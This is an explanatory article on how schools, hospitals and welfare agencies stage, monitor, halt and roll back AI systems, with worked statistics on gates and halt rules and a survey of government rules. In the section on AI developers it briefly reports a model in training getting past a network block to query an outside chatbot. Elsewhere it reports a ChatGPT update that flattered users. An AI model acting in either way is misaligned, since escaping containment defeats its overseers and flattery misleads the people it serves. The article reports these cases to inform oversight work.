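# Staged rollout and rollback of AI in schools, health care and welfare

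## What staged rollout, halt criteria and rollback mean

Schools, hospitals and welfare agencies use AI systems to read scans, tutor pupils, draft case notes and sort benefit claims. Many introduce these systems through a staged rollout, starting with a few people, sites or types of case and widening use in planned steps. Before launch, they should decide which findings would make them stop and how the service would then run without the AI.

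The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto took a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage, through the early steps. These infants typically have an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some have more invasive tests with a radioactive tracer and a catheter. The model was meant to identify from the ultrasound images which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. This might spare the other children some of the testing. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, report that the model did well on images held back from the original dataset, with an AUROC of 0.90. This means that, given one obstructed and one unobstructed kidney picked at random, it would rank the obstructed one as riskier 90% of the time.

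Between August and December 2020, the team ran the model on new patients as they came in, while doctors treated them as usual and never saw its predictions. The model classed all 523 kidneys as obstructed, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

The researchers at first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adjusting for age and side moved the score to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second round on 711 kidneys. The retrained model still wrongly flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

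Most of the terms used in staged rollout apply to this case. In a *silent trial*, the system runs on live cases but the people who make the decisions do not see its output. A *signal* is any measured or reported fact that may show harm or failure, such as the collapse in the score in this case, a successful appeal or a run of complaints. *Drift* is a change over time in the cases a system handles, or in how well it performs on them. A *gate* is the decision point between two stages, with the conditions the system must meet to go on. A *halt criterion* is a condition, written down before launch, that requires the agency to pause or withdraw the system. A *pause* is a temporary stop while staff examine a problem, and a *rollback* is a return to the previous version or to working without the AI. The *fallback* is the way of working, usually manual, that takes over when the AI is off.

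At a gate, whoever wants to expand the system must justify doing so, and a system that fails stays at its current stage. A halt criterion applies at any time between gates. Halting tends to meet more resistance because it takes away something people already use.

In a halt criterion, the choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. The Toronto team aimed for 90% sensitivity, the share of obstructed kidneys that the model catches, because a missed obstruction is the most harmful error. In the failed trial, sensitivity was 100% because the model flagged every patient. A halt criterion based only on missed cases would not have detected the failure.

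### The usual stages

Rollouts differ in the number and names of their steps. For instance, the Australian Government's *AI transition stages and dimensions* has three. Five steps cover most of what agencies do.

An **offline test** runs the system on past or invented cases. It is cheap, harms nobody, and shows whether the system can do the task at all. But the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so the test can miss problems that both sets share. In Toronto, the test images were a random fifth of the original dataset and had the same file format as the rest, so offline testing on them could not have exposed the fault. Welfare data have a further problem because an agency knows about fraud only in the files that someone chose to investigate.

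A **silent trial** runs the AI on live work, but nobody acts on its output. This tests the AI under conditions that past data may miss, which *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* lists as the real mix of cases, variation in how staff take the images, and the setting in which the work happens. The team can also compare each prediction with what happened to a patient whom the AI did not influence. In an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team called its silent trial "shadow mode", and the hidden results went into the system's safety case, the written argument that it is safe enough to use. Neither the terms nor the method is settled. The 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a finding by Tikhomirov and colleagues that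 healthcare has no formal guidance on silent trials.

In **supervised use on live cases**, a member of staff sees the AI's recommendation and approves or changes it before it takes effect. Unlike a silent trial, this shows how people behave once they see the output. Staff may ignore good advice, approve bad advice, or spend more time checking than the system saves. This is also the first stage that can show whether the AI improves results. An accurate kidney prediction helps a child only if the doctor orders fewer tests or operates sooner because of it. *AI as an intervention* recommends judging medical AI by patient outcomes and safety.

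Agencies often report *concordance* at this stage, the share of cases in which the AI and a human reviewer reach the same decision. High concordance can mean either that the AI is usually right or that the reviewer has stopped checking its answers. To help distinguish the two, agencies can also measure concordance in the silent trial, when the reviewer has not seen the AI's answer. If concordance rises sharply once reviewers can see the answer, they may be deferring to it.

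In **limited independent use**, the AI decides without prior approval, but only for a narrow class of cases, such as routine renewals at one office. Errors that reviewers used to correct now reach the public. The agency learns how many there are and whether its after-the-fact checks, complaints desk and appeals can catch them.

**Full use** extends the system to every eligible case. Some harms are too rare to appear in a pilot of a few hundred people. Others develop only with scale or time, as applicants learn what the system rewards, managers cut funding for the old method, staff lose practice at it, and the mix of cases changes. Halt criteria therefore have to stay in force after the last gate. A system doesn't have to reach this stage, and an agency can reasonably decide to keep an AI under case-by-case supervision permanently.

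### Where the idea comes from

These methods come from software companies. In *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Hilton (2017) describes how years of outages led Google's engineers to assume that every new release may contain a bug. They therefore send a small part of the traffic to the new version, called the canary, and compare it with the old version, the control. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but only 1% of all requests fail because the canary gets 5% of the traffic. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the release system can automatically pause and reverse the change.

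Several details of this practice carry over to public services. A failure rate of 1% may not show up in the overall statistics, so engineers have to break the figures down by version. An agency that pilots an AI in one office needs separate figures for that office for the same reason. Google also warns against comparing a service before and after a change, since weekdays differ from weekends regardless of the software. It describes a counterpart to the silent trial, in which engineers copy live traffic to the new version and discard its responses. The required duration is awkward for public services, because a canary test should last at least as long as it takes to process one unit of work. That takes seconds for a web page but can take many months for a benefit decision that someone may appeal.

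The practice of separating those who run a test from those who judge it comes from clinical trials. In many large trials, an independent committee reviews each treatment group's results as they come in, while the investigators remain blind to them, and it can recommend that the trial stop. The investigators write the stopping rules into the trial plan beforehand, because they and their sponsor have a stake in carrying on. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a US trial of heart-rhythm drugs, halted two of the drugs on its monitoring board's advice because patients taking them were dying more often than those on placebo. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs in the hope of preventing such deaths, which is a fair argument for having the results reviewed by a committee with no attachment to the theory behind a treatment.

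The form of staged rollout that governments know best is the policy pilot, in which a ministry tries a measure in a few places and compares them with others before it goes national. Mexico's cash-transfer programme Progresa, which began in 1997, enrolled some villages before others, and evaluators used the later villages as the comparison. Such pilots are good at estimating whether a policy works on average, but weaker as a safeguard. Most are designed to find out whether and how to expand, and few have criteria set in advance for ending the scheme. Pilot sites are often volunteers with extra money and attention, and a minister may announce the national launch before the results are in.

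### How AI developers gate and pause their own models

AI companies now apply similar steps to their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese press summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI has also built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

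The same summary describes a real incident on September 20, when a model in training got past a network block and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. A fast switch shortens only the last step, since someone still has to understand the problem and decide to use the switch.

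Limited use can reveal problems to a developer, as a pilot does for an agency. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that use by a small group of the company's staff exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward.

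A company's halt criteria are mostly promises it makes to itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that rival developer Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped the commitment in February 2026. An agency that writes its own halt criteria can drop them just as easily, unless a law, a contract or an outside body holds it to them.

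### Three things called rollback

When officials say they can "roll back" an AI system, they may mean any of three operations, which take very different amounts of time.

The quickest form of rollback is to restore an earlier software version. Some operators keep two complete copies of a system, one in use and one on standby. Google calls reversal "trivial" in this case because it only means pointing traffic back at the old copy, which can take minutes, but the arrangement requires twice the computing resources. Rollback takes longer for larger services. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the full return to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours.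 Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but offline tests and a small user trial looked good, and the company went ahead.

Returning a service to its fallback is harder, because the old process depends on people. An agency cannot restore it immediately if caseworkers have left, new staff never learned the manual procedure, or the paper forms and the budget have gone. Returning may take a day if the agency has kept the old process running alongside the AI, but many months of hiring and training if it has not. Evidence on this is thin even in medicine, where *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct research on how organisations retire their models.

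*Redress*, the slowest operation, means finding and correcting the decisions a faulty system has already made and compensating the people affected. Restoring the old software does not help a family that has repaid a debt it never owed, or a pupil whom a school has turned away. The agency has to work out which cases the faulty version handled, which it can do only if it recorded them. It must then decide each case again under the rules in force at the time, trace people who have moved or died, make repayments, and undo the effects on other benefits, tax or debt collection. Disputes over liability can add years. Australia stopped the income averaging behind its automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, in 2019, and its government was still agreeing compensation in 2025. Some losses, such as a missed year of treatment, can be remedied only with money.

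An agency that can shut down an AI system quickly may therefore still face a large redress bill. Every day between the first wrong decision and the shutdown adds to that bill, so detecting errors early matters more than shutting the system down fast.

### What makes public services different

A benefit claimant cannot take the claim to a competing welfare office, and most parents cannot easily change schools mid-year, whereas a person who dislikes a chatbot can use another one. Being unable to leave is unfair to people in a bad pilot, and it also deprives the agency of the information companies get when customers leave. A public body keeps its caseload however badly the system performs, so it has to look for problems through audits, appeals and complaints, though the people with the most to lose are often the least likely to complain.

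Entitlements are also set by law. A software firm can let 1% of requests fail during a test because users can click again. But wrongly refusing a payment to a claimant who meets the legal conditions is unlawful, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes on average than the staff it replaced. An agency may also need express legal authority to treat similar people differently during a rollout, whether by where they live or by random selection.

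Whether an AI reading tutor helped may be unclear until the end of the school year, and whether a child protection decision was right may stay unclear for much longer. Early halt criteria therefore have to use indirect measures, such as the error rate in a checked sample, how often staff override the system, or the share of appeals that succeed. These measures are available sooner, but each can look good while the outcome itself gets worse.

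Stopping a system can also cause harm. When a company pauses a new product, customers mostly carry on with the old one. But if an agency pauses an AI system that processes housing claims and has too few staff to take over, claims will queue up and people may lose their homes while they wait. A usable halt criterion therefore has to include a plan for the cases already waiting. The halt can also be partial. For example, an agency might let the system go on approving claims while a person takes over every refusal. The agency would accept some overpayment during the pause so that people entitled to money keep receiving it.

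## How a halt rule is set and what it can detect

A halt rule turns a halt criterion into instructions precise enough that two people with the same figures would make the same decision. Writing one requires seven choices, which the table shows for a hypothetical benefits office where an AI system decides housing claims.

| Part of the rule | The office's choice |
|---|---|
| Signal | Refusals that a senior caseworker, rechecking the file without seeing the AI's answer, finds to be wrong |
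| Comparison | The caseworkers' own error rate on refusals, 2% last year |
| Threshold | 10 or more wrong refusals |
| Number of cases | 250 refusals, picked at random |
| Frequency | Once a month |
| Who decides | The head of appeals, who does not report to the project's manager |
| What follows | Caseworkers take over all refusals the same day and recheck those made since the last clean sample |

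If the office left the number of cases out of the halt rule, one mistake in the first five files would count as an error rate of 20%. Last year's error rate of 2% is an easy benchmark to use, but it becomes outdated if harder claims start to arrive. Letting caseworkers decide a random share of new claims gives a fairer benchmark but takes more staff time.

A halt rule can use a signal other than an average. Netflix engineers track how long a video takes to start playing, and Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, note that a faulty release can leave the mean unchanged while a few viewers wait far longer. Similarly, the average wait for benefit payments can stay the same while a few claimants wait far longer.

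*Design and preliminary report of a randomized phase IIb clinical trial* describes a cancer vaccine trial with a nearly complete halt rule. Once at least 10 people had enrolled, the investigators planned to halt the trial if 20% of participants had a severe (grade 3) adverse event, not counting expected reactions to the vaccine. A single life-threatening or fatal event (grade 4 or 5) would also have triggered a halt. A medical monitor reviewed severe events weekly, and after a halt the team would have consulted the trial's safety board about changing or ending the study.

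The minimum of 10 people prevents the first severe event from ending the trial, but the trial could still easily halt by chance. If the true rate of severe events were 10%, half the limit, there would still be a 26% probability of two or more among the first 10 participants.

### Passing or failing a gate by luck

The same arithmetic applies to a gate. Suppose an agency requires more than 98% concordance in 250 cases, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does for an AI system that renews prescriptions, before a further gate of more than 99% in the next 1,000. Since 98% of 250 is 245, the AI must agree with the reviewer in at least 246 cases and can disagree in at most 4. If *d* is the true rate of disagreement, the chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 disagreements:

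P(pass) = Σ C(250, x) × dˣ × (1 − d)²⁵⁰⁻ˣ, for x = 0 to 4

C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the 250 cases are the disagreements. The 1,000-case gate works the same way, with at most 9 disagreements.

| True concordance | Chance of passing the 250-case gate | Chance of passing the 1,000-case gate |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | below 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 98.5% | 68% | 7% |
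| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

A system at 97%, clearly below the standard, passes the smaller gate about one time in eight. If the developer may try again after failing, the chance of passing rises to 24%, so the rule should state how many attempts it allows.

The larger gate separates good systems from bad ones much better, but it is stricter than it looks. A system with a true agreement rate of 99% averages ten disagreements in 1,000 cases, but the gate allows only nine, so the system fails 54% of the time. Its chance of passing both gates is 41%. An agency that would be satisfied with 99% should therefore set a lower threshold or accept that it will reject many systems it wanted.

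These figures assume that each case fails independently of the others. Software faults often affect a whole batch, such as every claim made on one form. When they do, 250 cases from a single week may provide much less information than the table implies.

They also treat the reviewer as correct. If the AI never erred but the reviewer did in 2% of cases, concordance would be 98% and the AI would fail the smaller gate more often than it passed. Reviewers can also change their habits. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked staff at two NHS trusts to accept or reject AI readings of chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed flat at one trust. At the other it rose from about 70% to a little over 80%, according to the fitted model. Without the true diagnoses, the team could not tell whether this was justified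 trust or deference. Each site had only four readers, but the result is reason enough to have some of the cases that count towards a gate rechecked by a second person who has not seen the AI's answer.

### Harms too rare for a pilot to show

A clean record in a small pilot is weak evidence of safety. If a harm strikes a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

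p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 250 cases without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1.2%. In a service that handles 100,000 cases a year, that would mean about 1,200 people harmed each year.

The same formula can also give the size of pilot an agency needs. For a harm that occurs in one case in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A pilot of 250 cases has a 22% chance, and two gates totalling 1,250 cases have a 71% chance. These figures apply only if the agency recognises every instance of the harm. If audits and complaints reveal only half of the instances, it needs about 6,000 cases for the same 95% chance.

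Detecting an increase in a harm that already occurs takes even more cases. Suppose one case in 1,000 goes badly wrong under the old system and the AI doubles that rate. Over 10,000 cases, the agency would expect 10 such events under the old system and 20 with the AI. A rule that halts the rollout at 16 events would stop a harmless system about 5% of the time and catch the doubling about 84% of the time. Few pilots in a single school district or hospital will reach 10,000 cases, so for rare harms the agency has to rely on monitoring after launch or on pooling figures with other agencies.

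### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An agency that checks more often will catch problems sooner, but it is also more likely to halt a system because of chance variation. In the example, if the system is no worse than the benefits office's own caseworkers, each monthly sample still has a 3% chance of triggering a halt. Over a year of monthly samples, the chance of at least one needless halt is 31%.

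Clinical researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers had analysed results during 33 of them. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about early stopping, 22 had no rule for it. Some of the rest repeated an ordinary significance test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time if used once. Pocock calculated that repeating the test on the same growing set of results raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty; with unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain.

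Lindon and colleagues found the same habit at Netflix, where developers repeatedly ran the release system's tests to try to catch faults early, even though the tests were designed for a single analysis.

**Group sequential boundaries** suit a pilot with a planned end. The agency fixes the number of looks in advance and demands stronger evidence at each, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole pilot stays near 5%. Let Z be the difference between the AI group and the comparison group divided by its standard error, a measure of how far the gap exceeds ordinary chance variation. The pilot stops at look *k* if Z reaches a boundary u. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives two common forms for equally spaced looks:

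Pocock: uₖ = c

O'Brien-Fleming: uₖ = c / √Iₖ

Here Iₖ is the amount of information collected by look *k*, and the designer picks the constant c, which differs between the two forms, to give the desired overall false alarm rate. The Haybittle-Peto rule needs no formula. It demands a p-value below 0.001 at every early look and uses the ordinary 0.05 at the end, which adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the overall false alarm rate over five looks. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares all three boundaries for a trial with five looks. The p-values needed to stop are roughly these:

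| Look | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Pocock illustrates the drawback of his own boundary with a lymphoma trial. At the fifth look, 53% of patients on one drug combination had responded, compared with 34% on the other. This difference would have been significant on an ordinary test, but the p-value was above his boundary's threshold of 0.0158, so he judged the result interesting but inconclusive. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries keep the threshold at the final look close to that of an ordinary test, and they need few extra participants. The kidney trial in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* planned three looks and needed 560 patients instead of 546.

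The O'Brien-Fleming boundary makes stopping hardest at the beginning. It is popular for trials that hope to show a benefit, where a lucky start could end the study too soon, but it is a poor fit for a rule meant to protect people from harm. An agency worried about early damage would do better with Pocock's flat boundary, or with a separate boundary for harm that is easier to cross. If the agency cannot keep to a timetable for its analyses, it can use an alpha-spending function, which sets each threshold according to the share of the planned outcome data collected so far.

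**Cumulative sum charts**, or CUSUM charts, suit a service with no end date. The chart keeps a running score that rises after each error and falls slightly after each correct case, but never below zero. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the standard form for yes-or-no outcomes, where θ₀ is the acceptable error rate and θ₁ the rate the agency wants to detect:

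Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + W)

W = ln(θ₁/θ₀) after an error

W = ln[(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)] after a correct case

An alarm sounds when the score S passes a limit *h*. With an acceptable error rate of 1% and an unacceptable one of 3%, each error adds 1.10 and each correct case subtracts 0.02, so it takes 54 correct cases to cancel one error. If the limit is 4 and the true rate jumps to 3%, the alarm takes about 300 cases on average to sound. The score stops at zero because, in a simple running total, correct cases from a good year could offset the errors of a later bad month. For a mixed caseload, a risk-adjusted chart replaces the single acceptable rate with each person's predicted risk, so that a run of difficult cases does not look like a decline in the system's performance.

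Raising the chart's limit, *h*, reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three limits on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with 48 runs at each limit and an artificial shift in every run. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but detections only from 41 to 38. The average delay for detected shifts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. The higher limit seems better unless a monitoring period is as long as a school term.

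Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, ran a CUSUM chart on breast-imaging AI. The chart detected a large, sudden drift within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. It tracked only the share of scans that the AI classified as negative, so monitoring did not have to wait for diagnoses.

**Tests valid at any time** let an agency look after every case and stop whenever it likes. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe them as bets against the system. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. After each case the stake changes by the ratio of two probabilities, that of the result if the system falls short by a margin δ and that of the result if it just meets its standard *q*:

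E = Π p(Yₖ; q − δ) / p(Yₖ; q)

If the system meets its standard, the auditor cannot expect to profit from such bets. The chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the auditor looks. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the agency halts when the stake reaches 20. With a standard of 99% correct and a margin of two percentage points, each error triples the stake and each correct case shrinks it by 2%, so three errors in a row at the start would trigger a halt.

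This simple version counts all past cases, so a long run of correct ones delays its response to new errors. After 250 correct cases, the stake has fallen to 0.006, and it would take eight errors in quick succession to raise it to 20. A CUSUM chart with an equivalent limit would need three, though any CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough. To reduce the delay, Zhou and colleagues also build versions that test for a point at which performance changed.

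A test of this kind may also never end if nothing is wrong. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule, which ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. This gives the agency a maximum number of cases to plan for at a gate.

### Late outcomes, small groups and predictions that change the result

All these methods depend on finding out whether each decision was right, which often takes a long time in public services. If an office refuses 100 claims a week and appeals take six months, about 2,600 people will have been refused before the first appeal result can trigger a halt. The first appeals to finish may also be the simplest, so early results can be misleading. The office can reduce this distortion by comparing decisions after the same length of time, for instance the share of March refusals overturned within 90 days against the share for February.

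*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) handles the delay in learning outcomes by checking accuracy only up to the most recent case whose outcome should be known, while checking incoming data live. A live check would have suited the Toronto kidney model, whose images arrived in the wrong file format.

But a change in the data need not make decisions worse. A new housing estate may change the mix of claimants while the AI handles them just as well. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that such harmless shifts should not trigger a costly intervention. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance. Most medical AI seems to have neither test, since a review they cite found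 that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Averages can also hide serious failures in small groups. A system might decide 99.5% of cases correctly for most claimants but only 90% for the 5% who need an interpreter. Its overall accuracy would be 99%, and it would pass the 250-case gate 89% of the time. The sample would contain only about 12 people from the smaller group, and there is a 28% chance that all 12 would get a correct decision. The agency can fix this by sampling more people who need an interpreter.

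Checking many groups raises the risk of false alarms, just as repeated looks do. Ten separate tests at the 5% level give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the groups do not overlap. The usual correction is to test each group at 0.5%, which makes real failures harder to detect. The betting approach can avoid this problem by letting auditors use what they have found to choose which group to examine next. Zhou and colleagues report that such a search sometimes reached a firm conclusion after only 20 cases. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it shows only that this auditor's search found nothing.

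The hardest complication is that a prediction can change the outcome staff later use to check it. Suppose a hospital's AI flags 100 patients as likely to return within 30 days, and 40 of them would do so without help. Nurses follow up all 100 and prevent half of those returns, so the AI appears to have been right about 20% of the patients, when it would have been right about 40% without the follow-up. A rule that halts the AI when this figure falls below 30% would shut it down because the nurses' follow-up had succeeded.

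Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated this readmission problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). Acting on the predictions made the system's warnings look less accurate than they were and its reassurances look more accurate. A monitoring chart that ignored this effect was the fastest to detect a decline affecting all patients, partly because apparent performance had already dropped at launch, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios.

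One remedy is to assign follow-up partly at random, with known probabilities, and weight the results to correct for the AI's influence. This sped up detection only in some scenarios, and many hospitals would hesitate to do it. Another is to estimate from past records how likely staff were to treat each patient. This fails when staff almost always follow the AI, because hardly any high-risk patients are then left untreated for comparison. The method that detected problems best in the simulations checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group, given the treatment each patient received. However, an alarm from this method may reveal a flaw the model had from the start.

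Welfare agencies that investigate only the claims an AI flags similarly miss problems in the claims it doesn't flag. They can find some of these by also investigating a small random sample of the unflagged claims.

### Weighing a needless halt against a missed harm

The 5% false alarm rate in these examples is a convention. An agency can instead derive a threshold from what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the system is harmful. Let H be the cost of halting a sound system and M the cost of leaving a harmful one running until the next check. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. Halting is cheaper when

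p > H / (H + M)

Suppose a needless halt costs £20,000 in overtime and late payments. A harmful system would make two extra errors per 100 cases, or 180 over the 9,000 cases before the next check, and each error would cost £1,000 to correct. M, the cost of not halting a harmful system, is therefore £180,000, and the agency should halt as soon as the probability of harm passes 10%.

To turn this into a number of errors, the agency also needs a starting estimate, π, of how likely the system is to be harmful. By Bayes' rule, it should halt when the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the results are under a harmful system than under a sound one, exceeds (H/M) × (1 − π)/π. If a sound system errs in 1% of cases and a harmful one in 3%, then *x* errors in 250 cases give a ratio of 3ˣ × (0.97/0.99)²⁵⁰⁻ˣ. With one system in 20 harmful at the start, the thresholds come out as follows:

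| Cost of a missed harm | Halt at | Sound systems halted | Harmful systems missed | Share of halts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a needless halt | 8 errors | 0.4% | 52% | 86% |
| 9 times as much | 6 errors | 4% | 24% | 49% |
| 100 times as much | 4 errors | 24% | 6% | 17% |

Raising the halt threshold means stopping fewer sound systems but missing more harmful ones. Collecting more cases reduces both mistakes. With 500 cases and a halt at 10 errors, the agency would stop about 3% of sound systems and miss about 7% of harmful ones.

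Setting M honestly is the hard part. The agency pays for a needless halt out of its own budget, while a missed harm falls mostly on claimants, so an agency left to itself will tend to set M too low. It may also be too optimistic in its starting estimate. Publishing M and the starting estimate would at least let outsiders dispute them.

Medical trials often state their rules as probabilities too. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* recommends stopping when Pr(θ > θ* | data) > c, where θ is the true rate of harm, θ* is the highest acceptable rate and c is usually between 0.80 and 0.95. Such trials often start by assuming that every harm rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which implies a 96% probability that the rate exceeds 4% before anyone has been treated. The high cutoff partly offsets this pessimistic assumption, so it is less tolerant of harm than it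 looks beside the 10% above. Designers then simulate the trial and adjust c until the rule rarely stops an acceptable treatment. For one such rule, in a study of at most 30 patients coming off a drug, *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal* reports a 10% chance of stopping for harm if the true rate of serious events is 6%, 44% if it is 12%, and 93% if it is 24%. Any agency could publish equivalent figures for its own rule.

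A halt rule can be given to staff as a table of counts, so they do not need to do the calculation. The protocol in *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins* does this for a rule with a maximum acceptable rate of 4%. For example, the table requires a review of whether to continue after two serious events among the first 13 to 27 patients, three among 28 to 44, or ten among 158 to 177. The number of events needed rises more slowly than the number of patients because chance affects the observed rate less in a larger sample.

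### The case against hair-trigger rules

Halting at the first sign of trouble makes sense when a single event would be catastrophic, as in the vaccine trial. For ordinary errors, the false alarms do considerable harm. In the example above, if the rule halted at four errors in 250 cases, five out of six halts would stop sound systems. Each of these would create a backlog, and after several, staff would probably start to assume that the next alarm was also false. Lindon and colleagues describe a similar problem in software, where false alerts add manual work and slow down releases.

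An alarm also does not show what caused it. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which used routine maternity records, warns that a signal does not necessarily mean care has got worse and that any investigation should start by checking the data. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* likewise recommends that hospitals look for the root cause before they decide on a correction. If a clerk has entered a batch of outcomes wrongly, switching off the AI disrupts the service without correcting the data.

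Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious policy on 13 streams of data. It retrained a model only when enough outcomes were available, otherwise raised an alert, and tried each new version on part of the traffic so that it could roll back. On the streams where the researchers knew when the drift began, this policy retrained too early one-eighth to one-third as often as a policy that retrained at every alarm. But it usually did worse on an overall score that counted both errors and the resources used. When the score counted retraining as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and with it the rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The experiments gave every error the same weight, which is more appropriate for sales forecasts than for decisions about someone's home. They show that the drawbacks of safeguards can outweigh their benefits when errors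 do little harm and are easy to correct.

A public body can keep some of the speed of a low threshold by attaching different responses to different thresholds. The benefits office could check the files within a week if a monthly sample contains seven wrong refusals, and hand all refusals to caseworkers if it contains ten. A sound system would reach seven by chance in about 24% of months, which is acceptable for a check but far too often for a halt. The office could also let the head of appeals halt the system before the count reaches ten, but not let them keep the system refusing claims once it does.

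## What government rules require

Australia, the EU, the US and the UK have all issued rules or guidance on stopping AI systems in public services. Only the UK's include performance figures below which a service must pause. The others require an agency to monitor its system, report problems or discontinue use, but let the agency decide how bad results must be before it acts. Some of these requirements are in statutes, which bind everyone they cover, and others are in voluntary standards, which bind only the agencies that adopt them.

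### Australia requires staged rollout but only advises rollback

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers federal AI systems from design to retirement in 42 statements and 148 criteria. To meet the standard, an agency "must" satisfy the required criteria and "should" satisfy the recommended ones. However, the government "encouraged" agencies to adopt the standard, according to IDM's trade-press report *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*. For pilots, the standard serves only as guidance.

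Criterion 117 makes staged rollout a "must". Its full text is "Apply strategies for phased roll-out", with a note suggesting that agencies split traffic between the old and new versions or start with a subset of users. Criterion 118 adds readiness checks. Neither criterion sets conditions for moving from one step to the next, so an agency could comply by widening use on fixed dates.

Statement 36 covers rollback and is worded as a recommendation ("should") throughout. Criterion 120 advises agencies to define a rollout and rollback strategy that protects their data. Criterion 121 covers ways to shift traffic gradually between versions, and criterion 122 covers health checks before and during the shift. Criterion 123 advises having a mechanism to "revert to the last stable version in case of failure". This should happen automatically for a "pre-defined critical failure", while a person should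 analyse any other failure and decide what to do.

This division of labour is sensible, because software can detect a crash or a missing data field but cannot easily tell whether a run of refusals was lawful. However, the agency must define the critical failures itself, and the criterion gives no examples. A stable version can also be bad. The Toronto kidney model, for example, would have passed most software health checks, since it ran normally and returned a prediction for every kidney.

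A first release has no earlier version to go back to, so the agency needs a manual fallback. The closest rule is criterion 113, which requires agencies to have plans to keep critical systems running during disruptions. Its notes suggest testing those plans and reviewing their "failure indicators".

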